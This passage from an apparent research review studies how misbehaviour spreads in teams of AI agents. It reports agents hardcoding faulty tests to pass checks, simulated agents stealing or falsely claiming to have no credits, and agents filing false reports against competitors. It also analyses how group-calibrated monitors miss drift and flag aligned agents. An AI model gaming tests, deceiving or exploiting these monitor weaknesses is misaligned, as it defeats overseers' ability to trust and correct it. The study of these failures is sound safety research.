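These results show the effect a warning can have, but not how often agents would give one. Vaid had a model write the warnings from a fixed prompt. In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, only 60 of 1,260 agents posted anything in the team chat, but the agents' instructions told them not to discuss their tasks.

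### New problems and larger networks

Agents could carry the habit of cheating from one problem to the next. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Most of the carry-over therefore came from the conversation, which a company can clear.

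Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without any labels. The networks included one planted agent that cheated in every round and others that were planted to be honest. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when the planted honest agents kept silent, but was only 12% when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem, so whether a cheat spreads evidently depends a great deal on the task.

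Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, offer an explanation for such differences. They trained some agents to cheat, then passed those agents' code along chains of agents without that training. On hard tasks, cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheater was gone, and in one model it increased. In the chains where cheating increased, the code also came with more frequent and more persuasive justifications.

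Suppose each agent reads *k* accepted submissions, and a small share *x* of all accepted work consists of cheats. The chance that the agent sees a cheat is then about *kx*. Let θ be the chance that an agent that sees one cheat produces a working cheat of its own, so that about *k*θ*x* of all attempts are successful cheats. Let *u* be the chance that an agent solves the task honestly when it sees no cheats. Nearly all the other accepted work is honest, so the share of cheats in the next round is about *x* multiplied by

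*R* = *k*θ/*u*.

Cheating grows from a small start if *R* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With *k* = 5 and θ = 0.1, *R* is about 0.6 when agents solve 80% of tasks honestly, but about 1.7 when they solve 30%, because honest solutions make cheats a smaller share of accepted submissions. When a test is faulty, no correct solution can pass, so every accepted submission is a cheat. Vaid's problems were therefore close to the worst case. Cheating should spread less easily in teams whose tests are mostly sound.

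An agent that succeeds by cheating can also get more work. In some of the teams that Hu and colleagues studied, the agent that assigned tasks chose the cheating coder more often than an honest version of the same model. This could expose the rest of the team to more cheating even if the assigning agent did not cheat.

### When a teammate only talks

Ozer and colleagues found much smaller effects in 420 teams. Each team had three agents of the same model and a scripted teammate, which announced that it had cheated, described how it had reported the fault, or said nothing. The percentages of agents that cheated were:

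| Model | Silent teammate | Honest teammate | Cheating teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78 | 73 | 90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 45 | 98 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 73 | 77 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All models | 63 | 56 | 66 |

Averages hide most of a teammate's effect, because four of the seven models cheated either never or almost always, which left a teammate little room to change their behaviour. DeepSeek's cheating rate changed as sharply as those of some of Vaid's models. The instructions also help explain the high starting rates. They told every agent that its task would count as accepted when all tests passed, and that the team lead had criticised its three previous attempts. A similar sentence about acceptance had been enough to make Luna cheat 44% of the time.

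Many agents had also decided what to do before the teammate's message arrived, which was only after every agent had run its tests once. By then, 86% of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents and 68% of the Kimi agents had code that passed the faulty test. The Sol agents submitted their work without opening the message.

Finally, the teammate only sent messages. Each agent had a different task, so there was no code to copy, and no record confirmed that the check had accepted the cheat. Vaid's results fit this explanation. When a cheater recommended its approach in the chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 when nobody posted. The honest message had a larger effect than the admission of cheating in both studies, but it did not reduce cheating in a smaller test by Ozer and colleagues with teams of mixed models.

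The admission had a clearer effect on how agents explained themselves. Of the agents that cheated, 13.7% called it normal or common practice after hearing the cheating teammate, compared with 3.4% when the teammate was silent. For DeepSeek, the figures were 35.6% and 2.1%. Agents turned the teammate's claim that everyone does it into a rule for their own team, and rarely repeated the claim itself. One Kimi agent reasoned that "the team norm is to hardcode for broken suites", although only one teammate had said anything, in a single message.

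The AI judges that looked for such claims agreed only moderately with each other and with a human coder. But the difference was larger in the sample the human coded than in the judges' codes, so coding errors probably do not explain the result.

### Which agents hold out

Claude Opus 5.5 is the clearest example of a real holdout. It reported the fault in all 84 of Vaid's cases where it could see an accepted cheat, and it never cheated in 180 attempts in the experiment by Ozer and colleagues. When a teammate had admitted cheating, Opus told the user in more than 90% of its reports, compared with 87% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and no more than 20% for any other model. Two Opus agents also urged the teammate to tell its own user.

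This steadiness may not extend to other versions or situations. Hu and colleagues found nearly the reverse ranking of companies. Claude Opus 4.7 often copied cheats from a teammate's code, while GPT-5.5 almost never did so at its first attempt. They note that a model may fail to copy a cheat because it cannot get the cheat to work. Vaid considers this an unlikely explanation for Opus 5.5, which recognised and reported the fault each time.

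Other recent models have also resisted a bad example. Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash repair tasks with a contradictory test. In 53 runs, the models learned that a peer had edited the protected test and gone unpunished, but none of them edited it. A forged message claiming that someone in charge had authorised the edit had more effect. Sol then made the edit in 2 of 7 runs in one set-up, and Gemini did so in 1 of 5 in another.

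Zhang's evidence against peer influence is limited. No condition had more than seven runs per model, and some of the instructions stated that a peer's behaviour does not create permission. Zhang also counted only edits to the test file, so an agent that left the file alone but special-cased the test in its own code would have counted as respecting the boundary. Most of the Sol agents in the experiment by Ozer and colleagues took that approach.

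### Claude agents in a mixed society

Those experiments lasted only one task or a few rounds. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran simulated towns for 15 days. Each town had ten agents, which had to earn energy to survive and could vote on laws. The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. Four towns each used a different model, and a fifth mixed all four. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents committed no thefts, assaults or arson in their own town but committed some in the mixed one.

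Emergence AI's announcement, *Emergence World*, said that Claude agents had "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" and suggested that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from their peers. Desmarais's Euronews article, *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, repeated that Claude agents had contributed to the mixed town's crime but didn't say how much. The paper reports that the two Claude agents in that town committed three violations in 8,168 actions (0.04%), all by the same agent.

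These figures come from one run of each town. The company ran each set-up several times and says the towns ended similarly, but it does not report whether Claude agents broke these rules in the other mixed runs. Akkil and colleagues make no causal claim. The mixed town was also harsher, and seven of its ten agents died, so the Claude agent may have reacted to scarcity or attacks rather than adopted other agents' norms.

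The Claude agents were not law-abiding in their own town either. It had 18 confirmed cases of deception, more than any other town, and in nearly all of them an agent falsely claimed to have no credits left. The agents running xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast changed far more than Claude's, and for the better. Violations made up 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. If living with other models helped cause both changes, it improved the Grok agents' behavior much more than it worsened that of the Claude agents.

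### A norm or a borrowed method?

A cheat in a team's record also shows other agents how to pass a test that correct code cannot pass. Agents that copy it may have learned a useful method without forming any view of what their team does or approves of. Fixing the test would stop the cheating if agents had only copied a method, but might not if they had adopted cheating as a norm.

Several of Vaid's results suggest that agents cheated because they had been shown how. Cheating rose to 64% when the record showed a cheat and did not mention acceptance, and most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it rejected. Among agents that worked alone, showing a working cheat with no author raised the number that cheated from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and presenting it as a teammate's accepted work did not increase cheating further.

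Other results are hard to explain that way. Changing the label on identical code changed how many agents cheated. Agents followed a cheat in all 84 cases when Vaid presented it as a teammate's, compared with 72 of 84 when it was presented as their own earlier attempt. The sentence about acceptance made agents cheat without showing them any method. But it also worked on agents without teammates, so it shows that agents respond to approval from whoever grades the work, which is not yet a group norm.

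*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) provides a cleaner test, using a game that requires no special method. Agents in two arbitrarily named groups divided ten points among themselves and others. Before the final decision, each agent read a ten-round history that Chen had written. When the groups in the history favoured their own members, GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own group about 9 points more than the other. When everyone in the history shared equally, it favoured neither group. When its own group had favoured the outsiders, it gave the outsiders about 9 points more. All fifteen OpenAI models switched which group they favoured in this way, though some only slightly.

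An agent's ordinary record may not predict what it does in a group whose norms have drifted. GPT-6 Astra split the points equally in 590 of 592 replies when groups developed naturally, but gave its own group nearly 6 points more with a scripted history of favouritism. Its equal sharing had lasted because each game began with agents that shared equally. Claude Opus 5.5 largely ignored a history of favouritism towards its own group, but gave outsiders about 3 points more after its group had given them more.

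Chen also found that a single act changed how agents treated the member responsible, while repeated behaviour changed how they treated the whole group. When one member won a prize and shared it, agents were no more generous to the other members. If norms usually form through repetition, it is odd that a single cheat was enough for most of Vaid's agents. The coding result is therefore probably due in part to agents copying a method, encouraged by the check's approval, rather than learning a norm. Group approval also mattered in Chen's study. In most models, nearly all agents gave up a point to disown a member caught cheating, but when the rest of the group excused the cheater, that share fell by 56 to 81 percentage points in three models.

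Muralidharan and colleagues tested for a norm more directly by privately asking agents in a contribution game what was typical and what was acceptable. An agent that had given less than it called acceptable tended to give more in the next round, and this gap predicted its next move slightly better than the gap between its contribution and what it called typical. The researchers then replaced four of the twelve agents with agents that held a lower standard. The two groups nearly converged again within five rounds if the replacement came after twenty rounds, but some of the difference remained if it came after only ten. However, each agent saw its own answers in later rounds, and the questions alone raised contributions in all four models, so the test itself partly produced the norm it was measuring.

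Neither Vaid nor Ozer and colleagues asked their agents both questions. Researchers could ask a coding team both questions before and after a cheat appears, then give the team a new problem whose faulty test requires a different trick. If the agents looked for that trick and said that doing so was acceptable, copying the earlier method could no longer explain the cheating.

### Where the shuttle comparison holds and where it fails

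Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, find four mechanisms in the histories of Challenger and two other technological disasters. They are production pressure, false assurance from past success, the loss of information between parts of an organisation, and the weakening of independent oversight. Their argument concerns the companies that build AI. Applying it to teams of agents is a further step, and the experiments support only some of it:

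| | Shuttle programme | Agent teams |
|---|---|---|
| **Original standard** | Written design requirements | A written rule in every agent's instructions |
| **Source of acceptance** | Reviews, waivers and safe returns | An "accepted" label from an automatic check |
| **Pace** | Years, with small changes to the standard | Often one round, after a single cheat |
| **Pressure** | Launch schedules and an important customer | Two sentences about failed attempts in one study |
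| **Flow of information** | Warnings lost between layers of management | A record that every teammate could open |
| **Consequences for objectors** | Reduced responsibilities at work | A "rejected" label |

The two cases are most alike in that formal approval outweighed later warnings based on the original standard. Thiokol's engineers argued against a position that their company had already certified, and Vaid's honest agents warned against code that had already passed the check. Past success also misled both groups. A safe return was weak evidence that a damaged seal would hold again, while passing a faulty test was no evidence that the code was correct, only that the same trick would pass again.

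The largest difference is pace. NASA's managers recalculated limits and reclassified damage over several years, so each decision looked like a small extension of the last. Most of the agents that cheated went from obeying a rule to breaking it in one step, which is closer to contagion than to the gradual process Vaughan described. The chains studied by Hu and colleagues come closer to Vaughan's process, since justifications grew more persuasive along them, but this happened over a few handovers rather than years of review.

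The participants' beliefs probably differed as well. Most of NASA's managers thought they were following procedure, and nobody could be certain that a seal would fail. The agents' instructions clearly prohibited special-casing, though some agents may have read the acceptance as an exception. A team with vaguer instructions would be a better model of the shuttle programme.

The agents also had no careers to protect, and no lives depended on their code, so the experiments cannot show how much such stakes add to the pressure on an objector. They do show that a late warning can fail even without those stakes. Vaid could also give the same kind of warning to some teams before an acceptance and to others after it, and compare the results. Accident investigators could not make that comparison, since NASA held the teleconference about Challenger only once.

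## How does a detector calibrated to the group come to flag the aligned agents?

Vaid's honest agents could post warnings for their teammates, but a company that runs hundreds of agents cannot read every message. It may rely on an anomaly detector, a program that scores how unusual each agent's behaviour is and flags any agent whose score passes a limit. The score needs a standard of normal behaviour. The detector can get one without anyone writing it down by comparing each agent with the group's average, median or recent past, or with the other agents' replies. Once most of the group has drifted, all four comparisons can lead the detector to flag the agents that stayed aligned, but they do so at different points, and some raise no alerts for much of the drift.

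### The group average

A simple detector measures how many standard deviations each agent lies from the group's mean and flags any agent more than 3 away. Let *d* be the share of agents that have drifted. Suppose every drifted agent scores *x* on whatever the detector measures and every holdout scores 0. The mean is then *dx*, so a holdout lies *dx* below it and a drifted agent lies (1 − *d*)*x* above it. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean:

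√[*d*(1 − *d*)²*x*² + (1 − *d*)*d*²*x*²] = *x*√[*d*(1 − *d*)].

Dividing each distance by the standard deviation gives the two scores:

- A holdout lies √(*d*/(1 − *d*)) standard deviations below the mean.
- A drifted agent lies √((1 − *d*)/*d*) standard deviations above it.

The *x* cancels out, so in this simple case it makes no difference how badly the drifted agents behave. Only the share of agents on each side counts. In a team of twenty, the scores are:

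| Drifted agents | Drifted agent's score | Holdout's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4.4 | −0.2 |
| 2 | +3.0 | −0.3 |
| 5 | +1.7 | −0.6 |
| 10 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 15 | +0.6 | −1.7 |
| 18 | +0.3 | −3.0 |
| 19 | +0.2 | −4.4 |

The holdouts become the larger outliers once *d* passes ½. With a limit of 3, the detector flags drifted agents only while *d* is below 0.1, holdouts only once *d* is above 0.9, and no agents in between. It would flag the first of the twenty agents to drift, and a company that acted on that alert might stop the drift there. But if two agents drifted between checks, the detector would flag no agents until only one holdout remained, and then it would flag that holdout.

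Changing the limit does not remove the problem. Lowering it to 2 narrows the range in which the detector flags no one to *d* between 0.2 and 0.8, so it catches more of the early drift but also starts flagging holdouts sooner. With a limit of 3, the detector can never flag anyone in a team of ten or fewer, because no score in a group of *n* agents can exceed √(*n* − 1).

### One holdout or four

Real agents vary more than this. Suppose the twenty agents have a rule to follow on every task. Drifted agents skip it on about 40% of their tasks, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points among them. Holdouts skip it on 2% of theirs, perhaps by mistake.

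Some detectors use the median instead of the mean because a few extreme values hardly affect it. They measure spread by the median distance from the median, multiplied by 1.48 so that it matches the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. The table compares the two methods, assuming that the drifted agents' rates follow such a curve. It also shows the same agents' scores against a fixed reference from hypothetical tests before deployment, in which all twenty agents skipped the rule at a rate of about 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.01.

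| | One holdout, 19 drifted | Four holdouts, 16 drifted |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.381 | 0.324 |
| Standard deviation | 0.096 | 0.158 |
| **Holdout's score from the mean** | **−3.8** | **−1.9** |
| Median | 0.397 | 0.384 |
| Scaled median distance | 0.053 | 0.069 |
| **Holdout's score from the median** | **−7.1** | **−5.3** |
| **Holdout's score from the fixed reference** | **0** | **0** |
| **Typical drifted agent's score from the fixed reference** | **+38** | **+38** |

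In a detector that uses the mean, four holdouts pull the mean towards themselves and widen the standard deviation from 0.096 to 0.158, so each looks less unusual than a single holdout would. Statisticians call this masking. The effect is much weaker with the median, and all four holdouts stay far outside the limit. With a limit of 3, the mean-based detector flags a holdout only when it is the last one left. The median-based detector flags every holdout once about thirteen of the twenty agents have drifted.

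Engineers choose the median as the standard for safety, because a faulty minority cannot shift it. After the group has drifted, however, the aligned holdouts are the minority. They cannot shift the median either, so using it makes them more likely to be flagged.

Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, state the assumption behind this choice, which is that most evaluators are honest. In their system, "worker" agents answer a question and "evaluator" agents mark each answer on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts. The system combines the marks using a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' marks. With an honest majority, malicious evaluators that give full marks to bad answers have little effect. Jo and Park preferred this method to two others because it tolerates more malicious evaluators,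 up to just under half. But if most evaluators have drifted, the same calculation limits the influence of those that have not. The system selects answers and does not flag agents, but Jo and Park suggest using the stored marks later to reorganise the groups, so an agent that has not drifted could lose its place because of poor marks.

An aligned agent can be an outlier even without drift. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) points out that median-type rules come from machine learning, where they combine numerical updates, whereas agents in a team often work from different evidence. An honest agent may disagree with the others because it has read something they have not.

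### Which direction counts as bad

A company that measured rule-skipping directly would set an alarm only for high rates, so an agent that still followed the rule would not be flagged. The alarm would still miss the drift if its threshold were based on the group's behavior, because an agent that skipped the rule at the average rate would look normal.

Holdouts risk being flagged when the detector has no standard for which differences are bad. A program that compares the wording of replies, or the order in which agents use their tools, can measure a difference but not whether it is an improvement. Holdouts also risk being flagged when drift improves the number that the company watches, such as the acceptance rate in the leap-year example.

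### A baseline that absorbs the drift

A detector can also compare today's behaviour with the group's recent past. Suppose one of the twenty agents drifts each week and the baseline is the average of the previous four weeks. The baseline then reflects two and a half fewer drifted agents than the current group contains. The agents that haven't drifted become the larger outliers when the thirteenth agent drifts, rather than the eleventh, so this baseline delays the reversal by only about two weeks.

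The same baseline is also poor at detecting change in the group as a whole. Each week, the group's average differs from the baseline by only 2.5/20, or one eighth, of the gap between a drifted agent and a holdout. At the rates used above, that is less than 0.05, within the ordinary variation between drifted agents. Four weeks after the drift stops, the difference is zero and the group looks stable.

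Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, uses the term "reference contamination" for a detector's loss of sensitivity when its baseline absorbs the drift it should detect. Fernandez simulated an agent with six tools that at first chose safe tools 75% of the time, medium-risk ones 20% and risky ones 5%. From step 50, these probabilities moved steadily towards 15%, 75% and 10%. The agent never used a forbidden tool, so a program that only checked for hard violations raised no alert in 300 steps.

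Two detectors monitored the agent. One compared the agent's choices over the latest 30 steps with a rolling baseline of the agent's own history, which gradually filled with drifted choices. Its score peaked at 0.388 at step 261 and fell to 0.270 by step 299, although the agent had not gone back to its old behaviour. The other used a baseline frozen at admission, when the agent received permission to operate. Its score ended at 0.217 and continued to rise when Fernandez ran the simulation for 1,000 steps.

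The evidence for the frozen baseline is weaker than this contrast suggests. Fernandez tested three kinds of drift. In two of them, the rolling score ended above the frozen one, although the scores are hard to compare because they combine different measurements. In the third, the agent delegated tasks through longer and longer chains, and the rolling detector did worse because it did not measure chain length, not because of contamination. In the tool test, the frozen score did not reach its alarm level of 0.20 until step 256. The rolling score was close to its peak by then, so with a suitable alarm level it might have triggered just as early.

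These are small simulations by one author. The comparison used one random seed for each kind of drift, and the simulated agent was a table of probabilities rather than a language model. Fernandez expects the rolling score to approach zero over a long run but reports only the frozen detector's scores for the 1,000-step runs. The simulations show how contamination works but not how quickly it would hide drift in a real system.

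Network security has the same problem. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) notes that statistical baselines catch sudden changes well but may lose sensitivity when abnormal behaviour persists, which it calls "baseline normalisation". Many companies may also have no old baseline to return to. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, detecting drift between sessions requires a stored record of earlier behaviour, and the frameworks companies used to run agents in early 2026 did not keep one.

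A baseline can also add new behaviour without dropping the old. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a monitor that learns rules of normal behaviour from records of which tools agents use and in what order. Once it has learned a relation between tools, it keeps that relation as it processes more records. If those records included drifted work, the monitor would presumably come to accept the drifted behaviour. But it would also keep the original pattern, so it would be less likely to flag an agent that still followed it.

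### Agreement with peers

Some monitors have no separate baseline and score each agent by how closely it agrees with the others. Suppose two drifted agents, or two holdouts, always give identical replies, with a similarity of 1, while a drifted agent's reply has a lower similarity *s* to a holdout's. Averaged over the whole group, a holdout's similarity is (1 − *d*) + *ds* and a drifted agent's is *d* + (1 − *d*)*s*. The drifted agent's average is higher by

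(1 − *s*)(2*d* − 1),

which is negative when *d* is below ½ and positive when it is above. Agreement with peers therefore turns against the holdouts at the same point as the mean.

*BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor of this kind for finding agents that an attacker has taken over. A small neural network turns each agent's reply, together with those of its neighbours and the whole group, into a list of numbers. The monitor gives the highest anomaly score to the agent whose list is least similar, on average, to everyone else's. It then cuts the communication links of the three highest-scoring agents, a number chosen because attackers controlled exactly three agents in every test.

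Miao and colleagues trained this monitor on normal conversations, without examples of real attacks, and imitated attacks by adding random noise to some of the agents' numbers. The method worked fairly well against real attacks. In one test, attackers planted instructions to make agents answer common-sense questions wrongly. In a network where agents communicated through a central agent, the monitor reduced the attacks' success rate after three rounds from 50% to 22%.

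This monitor always flags someone because it removes a fixed number of agents. Applied to the team of twenty, it would correctly cut off the first three agents to drift. With four holdouts left, it would cut off three of them, and with one left, it would cut off that holdout and two drifted agents. The rest of the team would no longer receive warnings from the holdouts it cut off. Training the monitor on normal conversations does not prevent this, because it only teaches the monitor how to compare replies, and the score still depends on what the other agents are saying now. Miao and colleagues also tried a version that flags any agent whose score reaches a set limit. That version stopped attacks about as well as the original in some networks and less well in others.

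*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) leaves the comparison to the agents. Each agent scores its neighbours' replies, discards a set number of the lowest-scoring ones and uses the rest to revise its own answer. The method assumes that no agent has more faulty neighbours than the number of replies it discards. In a drifted team, a holdout might discard some drifted replies but still use many others to revise its answer, while its neighbours might all discard the holdout's reply.

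### A reference that follows the agents it has approved

*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that measures agents' activations, the numbers inside a language model as it works, rather than their replies. The monitor averages the activations of agents known to be behaving normally into a "prototype" and flags any agent whose activations are further from it than a set limit. This can catch attacks that leave the text looking harmless.

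When the agents work in rounds, the monitor updates the prototype after each round to 70% of the old prototype plus 30% of the average of the agents it has just classified as normal. Using only those agents is meant to keep attackers out of the reference, but it doesn't prevent slow drift. If activations are treated as points on a line and most agents' activations shift by the same small step each round, the prototype ends up 1/0.3, or about 3.3, steps behind the drifting agents. If the steps are small enough to keep that distance within the limit, the monitor never flags those agents. A holdout that stays where it started gets further from the prototype every round until the monitor flags it. The monitor then excludes the holdout from the next average, and the prototype keeps following the drifting agents.

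The monitor's response to a flagged agent could be worse than isolation. Xu and colleagues designed their monitor to repair flagged agents, because removing an agent can ruin a task that depends on its role. The monitor makes the agent answer again while pushing its activations towards the prototype, and it pushes harder the further away the agent was. At the largest distances, it replaces the agent's activations with the prototype. If the prototype has drifted, this repair would push an aligned agent towards the drifted behaviour.

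Xu and colleagues tested attacks rather than drift, so this outcome is an inference from their formulas. Their tests do support the assumption that the majority must be sound. Performance stayed high while attackers controlled up to half of the agents, then declined as the prototype became less reliable. They also say that attacks that gradually shift activations remain an open problem. They suggest averaging only behaviour that the monitor has classed as normal, but that would not stop drift in which every small step passes as normal.

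Letting the prototype move can improve detection. In one test, freezing it lowered the monitor's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.95 to 0.87. But when agents worked at their own pace, the monitor used a fixed prototype and still scored 0.93 on the same set of questions, so a fixed prototype does not always lower the score much.

### Monitors with a standard from outside

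Much of the appeal of the monitors described so far is that they don't require anyone to define good behaviour. In *MAADBench*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) measured how much detectors depend on having such a definition. They gave teams of agents puzzles with a known answer to every step, so a program could label each action as right or wrong, and then tested 25 methods of detecting the wrong ones. The methods relied heavily on labelled examples. The performance gap between methods with labels and methods without them was about 1.5 times as large as on ordinary tables of data.

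In some of the puzzle results, the typical action was also wrong. Agents running on GPT-4.1 failed 58.5% of the time at the step where they had to work out and apply the final change to a puzzle. A detector that learned what was normal from those steps alone would have learned mostly from mistakes. The agents made these mistakes independently or passed on earlier errors, so a majority can be wrong even when no norm has drifted. But in the data Ma and colleagues used to compare detectors, only about a fifth of all actions were wrong, so the comparison does not show how the 25 methods would perform if most actions were wrong.

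Other monitors compare agents with a written standard. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that checks each agent against its declared role and the company's security policies. It treats an agent that uses a tool outside its permissions as abnormal, no matter how many others do the same. The evidence is two case studies, of an email assistant and a general-purpose agent system from Microsoft, which show that such a monitor can work but not how often it makes mistakes.

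*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), by researchers at the bank Santander, proposes monitoring a whole group of agents against a fixed standard. The monitor compares how often the group makes each kind of decision with how often the bank expects it to. The expected frequencies don't change during an evaluation, and if the bank updates them later, it should keep the old version for auditors. The monitor doesn't flag individual agents, so it can raise an alert about a drifted majority without singling out an agent that hasn't drifted.

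In a simulation with eight kinds of action, one of them prohibited, this monitor gave a median warning of 65 steps before a violation, compared with 12 for a monitor that only counted prohibited actions. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues designed the drift to begin among the permitted actions, where only their monitor could detect it, and present the result as an illustration. A population monitor can also miss a change that leaves the overall frequencies the same, for example if some agents start refusing loans while others start approving more.

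### What happens when the company removes flagged agents

A false alarm does little harm if someone investigates it and leaves the agent alone. But if the company replaces or retrains the agent, the group changes, and so does the standard for the next check.

Suppose the team of twenty has four holdouts left. Every month, the company replaces the agent furthest from the mean with one trained on the team's accepted work. The new agent skips the rule at a rate of about 0.40. The table shows the team at the start of each month.

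| Month | Holdouts left | Mean | Standard deviation | Each holdout's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.324 | 0.158 | −1.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.343 | 0.143 | −2.3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.362 | 0.123 | −2.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.381 | 0.096 | −3.8 |

The remaining holdouts have not changed, but each replacement moves the mean away from them and shrinks the standard deviation. Behavior that got an unremarkable score in the first month scores well past the limit of 3 by the fourth. After the fourth replacement, the mean is 0.40 and no remaining agent follows the rule consistently. The final alert looks the most convincing, but much of its strength comes from the company's own replacements.

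This company acts on the most unusual agent even when its score is below 3. A company that acted only on scores above 3 would leave all four holdouts alone if its detector used the mean, but would flag all four at the first check if the detector used the median.

After the last holdout is gone, the effect of further replacements depends on what the company measures. If it replaces whichever agent is furthest from the mean skipping rate, it will remove heavy rule-skippers about as often as light ones, and the mean will stay near 0.40. If it looks only for low acceptance rates, and skipping the rule helps work pass, it will keep removing the agents that skip the rule least. In a team of twenty, the lowest skipping rate would typically be about 0.31. Replacing the agent at that rate with an average one raises the mean by about 0.005, and the mean will keep rising if the company repeats this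 each month.

If the company replaces the flagged agent with one that follows the rule, the mean does not move, and the next check is likely to flag either the newcomer or another holdout. But a newcomer that reads in the team's record that cheats were accepted may soon stop following the rule.

The same monthly routine works well when the majority follows the rule. If four of the twenty agents have drifted, they score about +2.0, the furthest from the mean. Replacing them one at a time with agents trained on the team's accepted work brings the mean back to about 0.02 in four months. The routine strengthens whichever side is larger when it begins, so its value depends on how often the majority is right.

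## What happens when AI agents report, outvote and punish one another?

A company can also leave correction to the agents by letting them report, outvote or fine one another. Unlike a statistical detector, agents can consider a teammate's reasons as well as how unusual its behaviour is. But they may be competing with the agent they judge, or repeating one another's verdicts.

### Reports that remove competitors

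Ye and Steinhardt tested peer reporting in three simulations, each lasting 15 rounds:

- In the marketing simulation, each agent advertised a product and earned a reward for every vote from 64 simulated social media users.
- In the chatbot simulation, two agents answered the same request, and the one that more of five simulated users preferred won.
- In the fishing simulation, agents took fish from a shared lake whose stock grew back, so one agent's overfishing left less for all of them.

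Every agent received written rules of conduct, but half were "bad" agents, likely to break them. In one version, the researchers made the bad agents by training a model further on bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to the simulations or to reporting. The good agents came from the same model after similar training on good advice and secure code. In three other versions, the researchers prompted the bad agents to win at all costs, and in two of these they also encouraged them to misuse reports. Any report immediately removed the reported agent, which then earned nothing more.

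In the marketing and chatbot simulations, a much larger share of the specially trained bad agents' reports were false, although nobody had taught or told them to lie. One reasoned that "it's always good to eliminate competition". Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism by how well it removed bad agents while sparing good ones. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random. Instant removal scored 3.14 in the fishery, but only 1.33 in marketing and 1.10 for chatbots, where it removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

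The fishery differed because a fishing agent benefits most from losing competitors that overfish, while a marketing agent benefits from losing any competitor, honest or not. Even a bad fishing agent therefore had a selfish reason to report real offenders. This held only for the bad agents that had learned from bad advice and insecure code. Agents told to win by any means reported almost everyone, and most of the fleet was gone within three rounds.

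A language model classified which reports were false. Its judgments matched those of a more expensive judge for 81% to 89% of agents. Most of its errors were missed violations, so some of the reports it counted as false were probably accurate.

### Making false reports costly

Checking each report with a small language model before acting on it improved the score in all 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent. However, an agent whose report failed the check could file another in the next round without penalty. Removing such agents worked very well against agents instructed to misuse reports. But good agents sometimes made mistakes and were removed too, and in one chatbot test this rule did worse than random removal.

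Ye and Steinhardt then gave each agent a reliability score based on its past reports:

*ρ* = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*)

Here *v* is the number of the agent's reports that the checker upheld and *f* is the number it rejected. A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a running total for its target, and the checker examines the target only when that total reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is therefore enough to trigger a check, but an agent with a record of false reports needs others to report the same target.

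An agent could still protect its score by mixing true reports with false ones. The final version of the mechanism prevents this by replacing *f* with *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*), so that each false report is penalized more than the last. The table shows the score of an agent whose reports are half true and half false, with *k* set to 3.

| Reports filed | Equal weights | Escalating penalties |
|---|---|---|
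| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.07 |

Against the bad agents trained on bad advice and insecure code, the five mechanisms scored as follows:

| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any report removes its target | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| The checker examines every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| A rejected report removes its author | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
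| Reliability score, equal weights | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reliability score, escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The version with escalating penalties was not always the best, but it came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations.

All of these mechanisms depend on a checker that applies the original rules. Ye and Steinhardt kept both the rules and the checker fixed, so their results show agents abusing enforcement rather than a standard that drifts. If the standard drifted, the improved mechanism could work against a holdout. Suppose the checker's standard for acceptable code came from a team in which most agents special-case tests, and a holdout reported three of them. The checker would reject all three reports, and the holdout's score would fall from 0.67 to 0.33, 0.17 and then 0.10. The holdout's reports alone would no longer trigger a check, while a drifted agent that reported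 the holdout would gain credibility. If the checker applied the written rule, the same three reports would raise the holdout's score to 0.83.

A checker does not necessarily drift when its team does. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments rejected nearly every cheat. But that reviewer compared the code with a clear rule, which a checker with vaguer instructions would not have.

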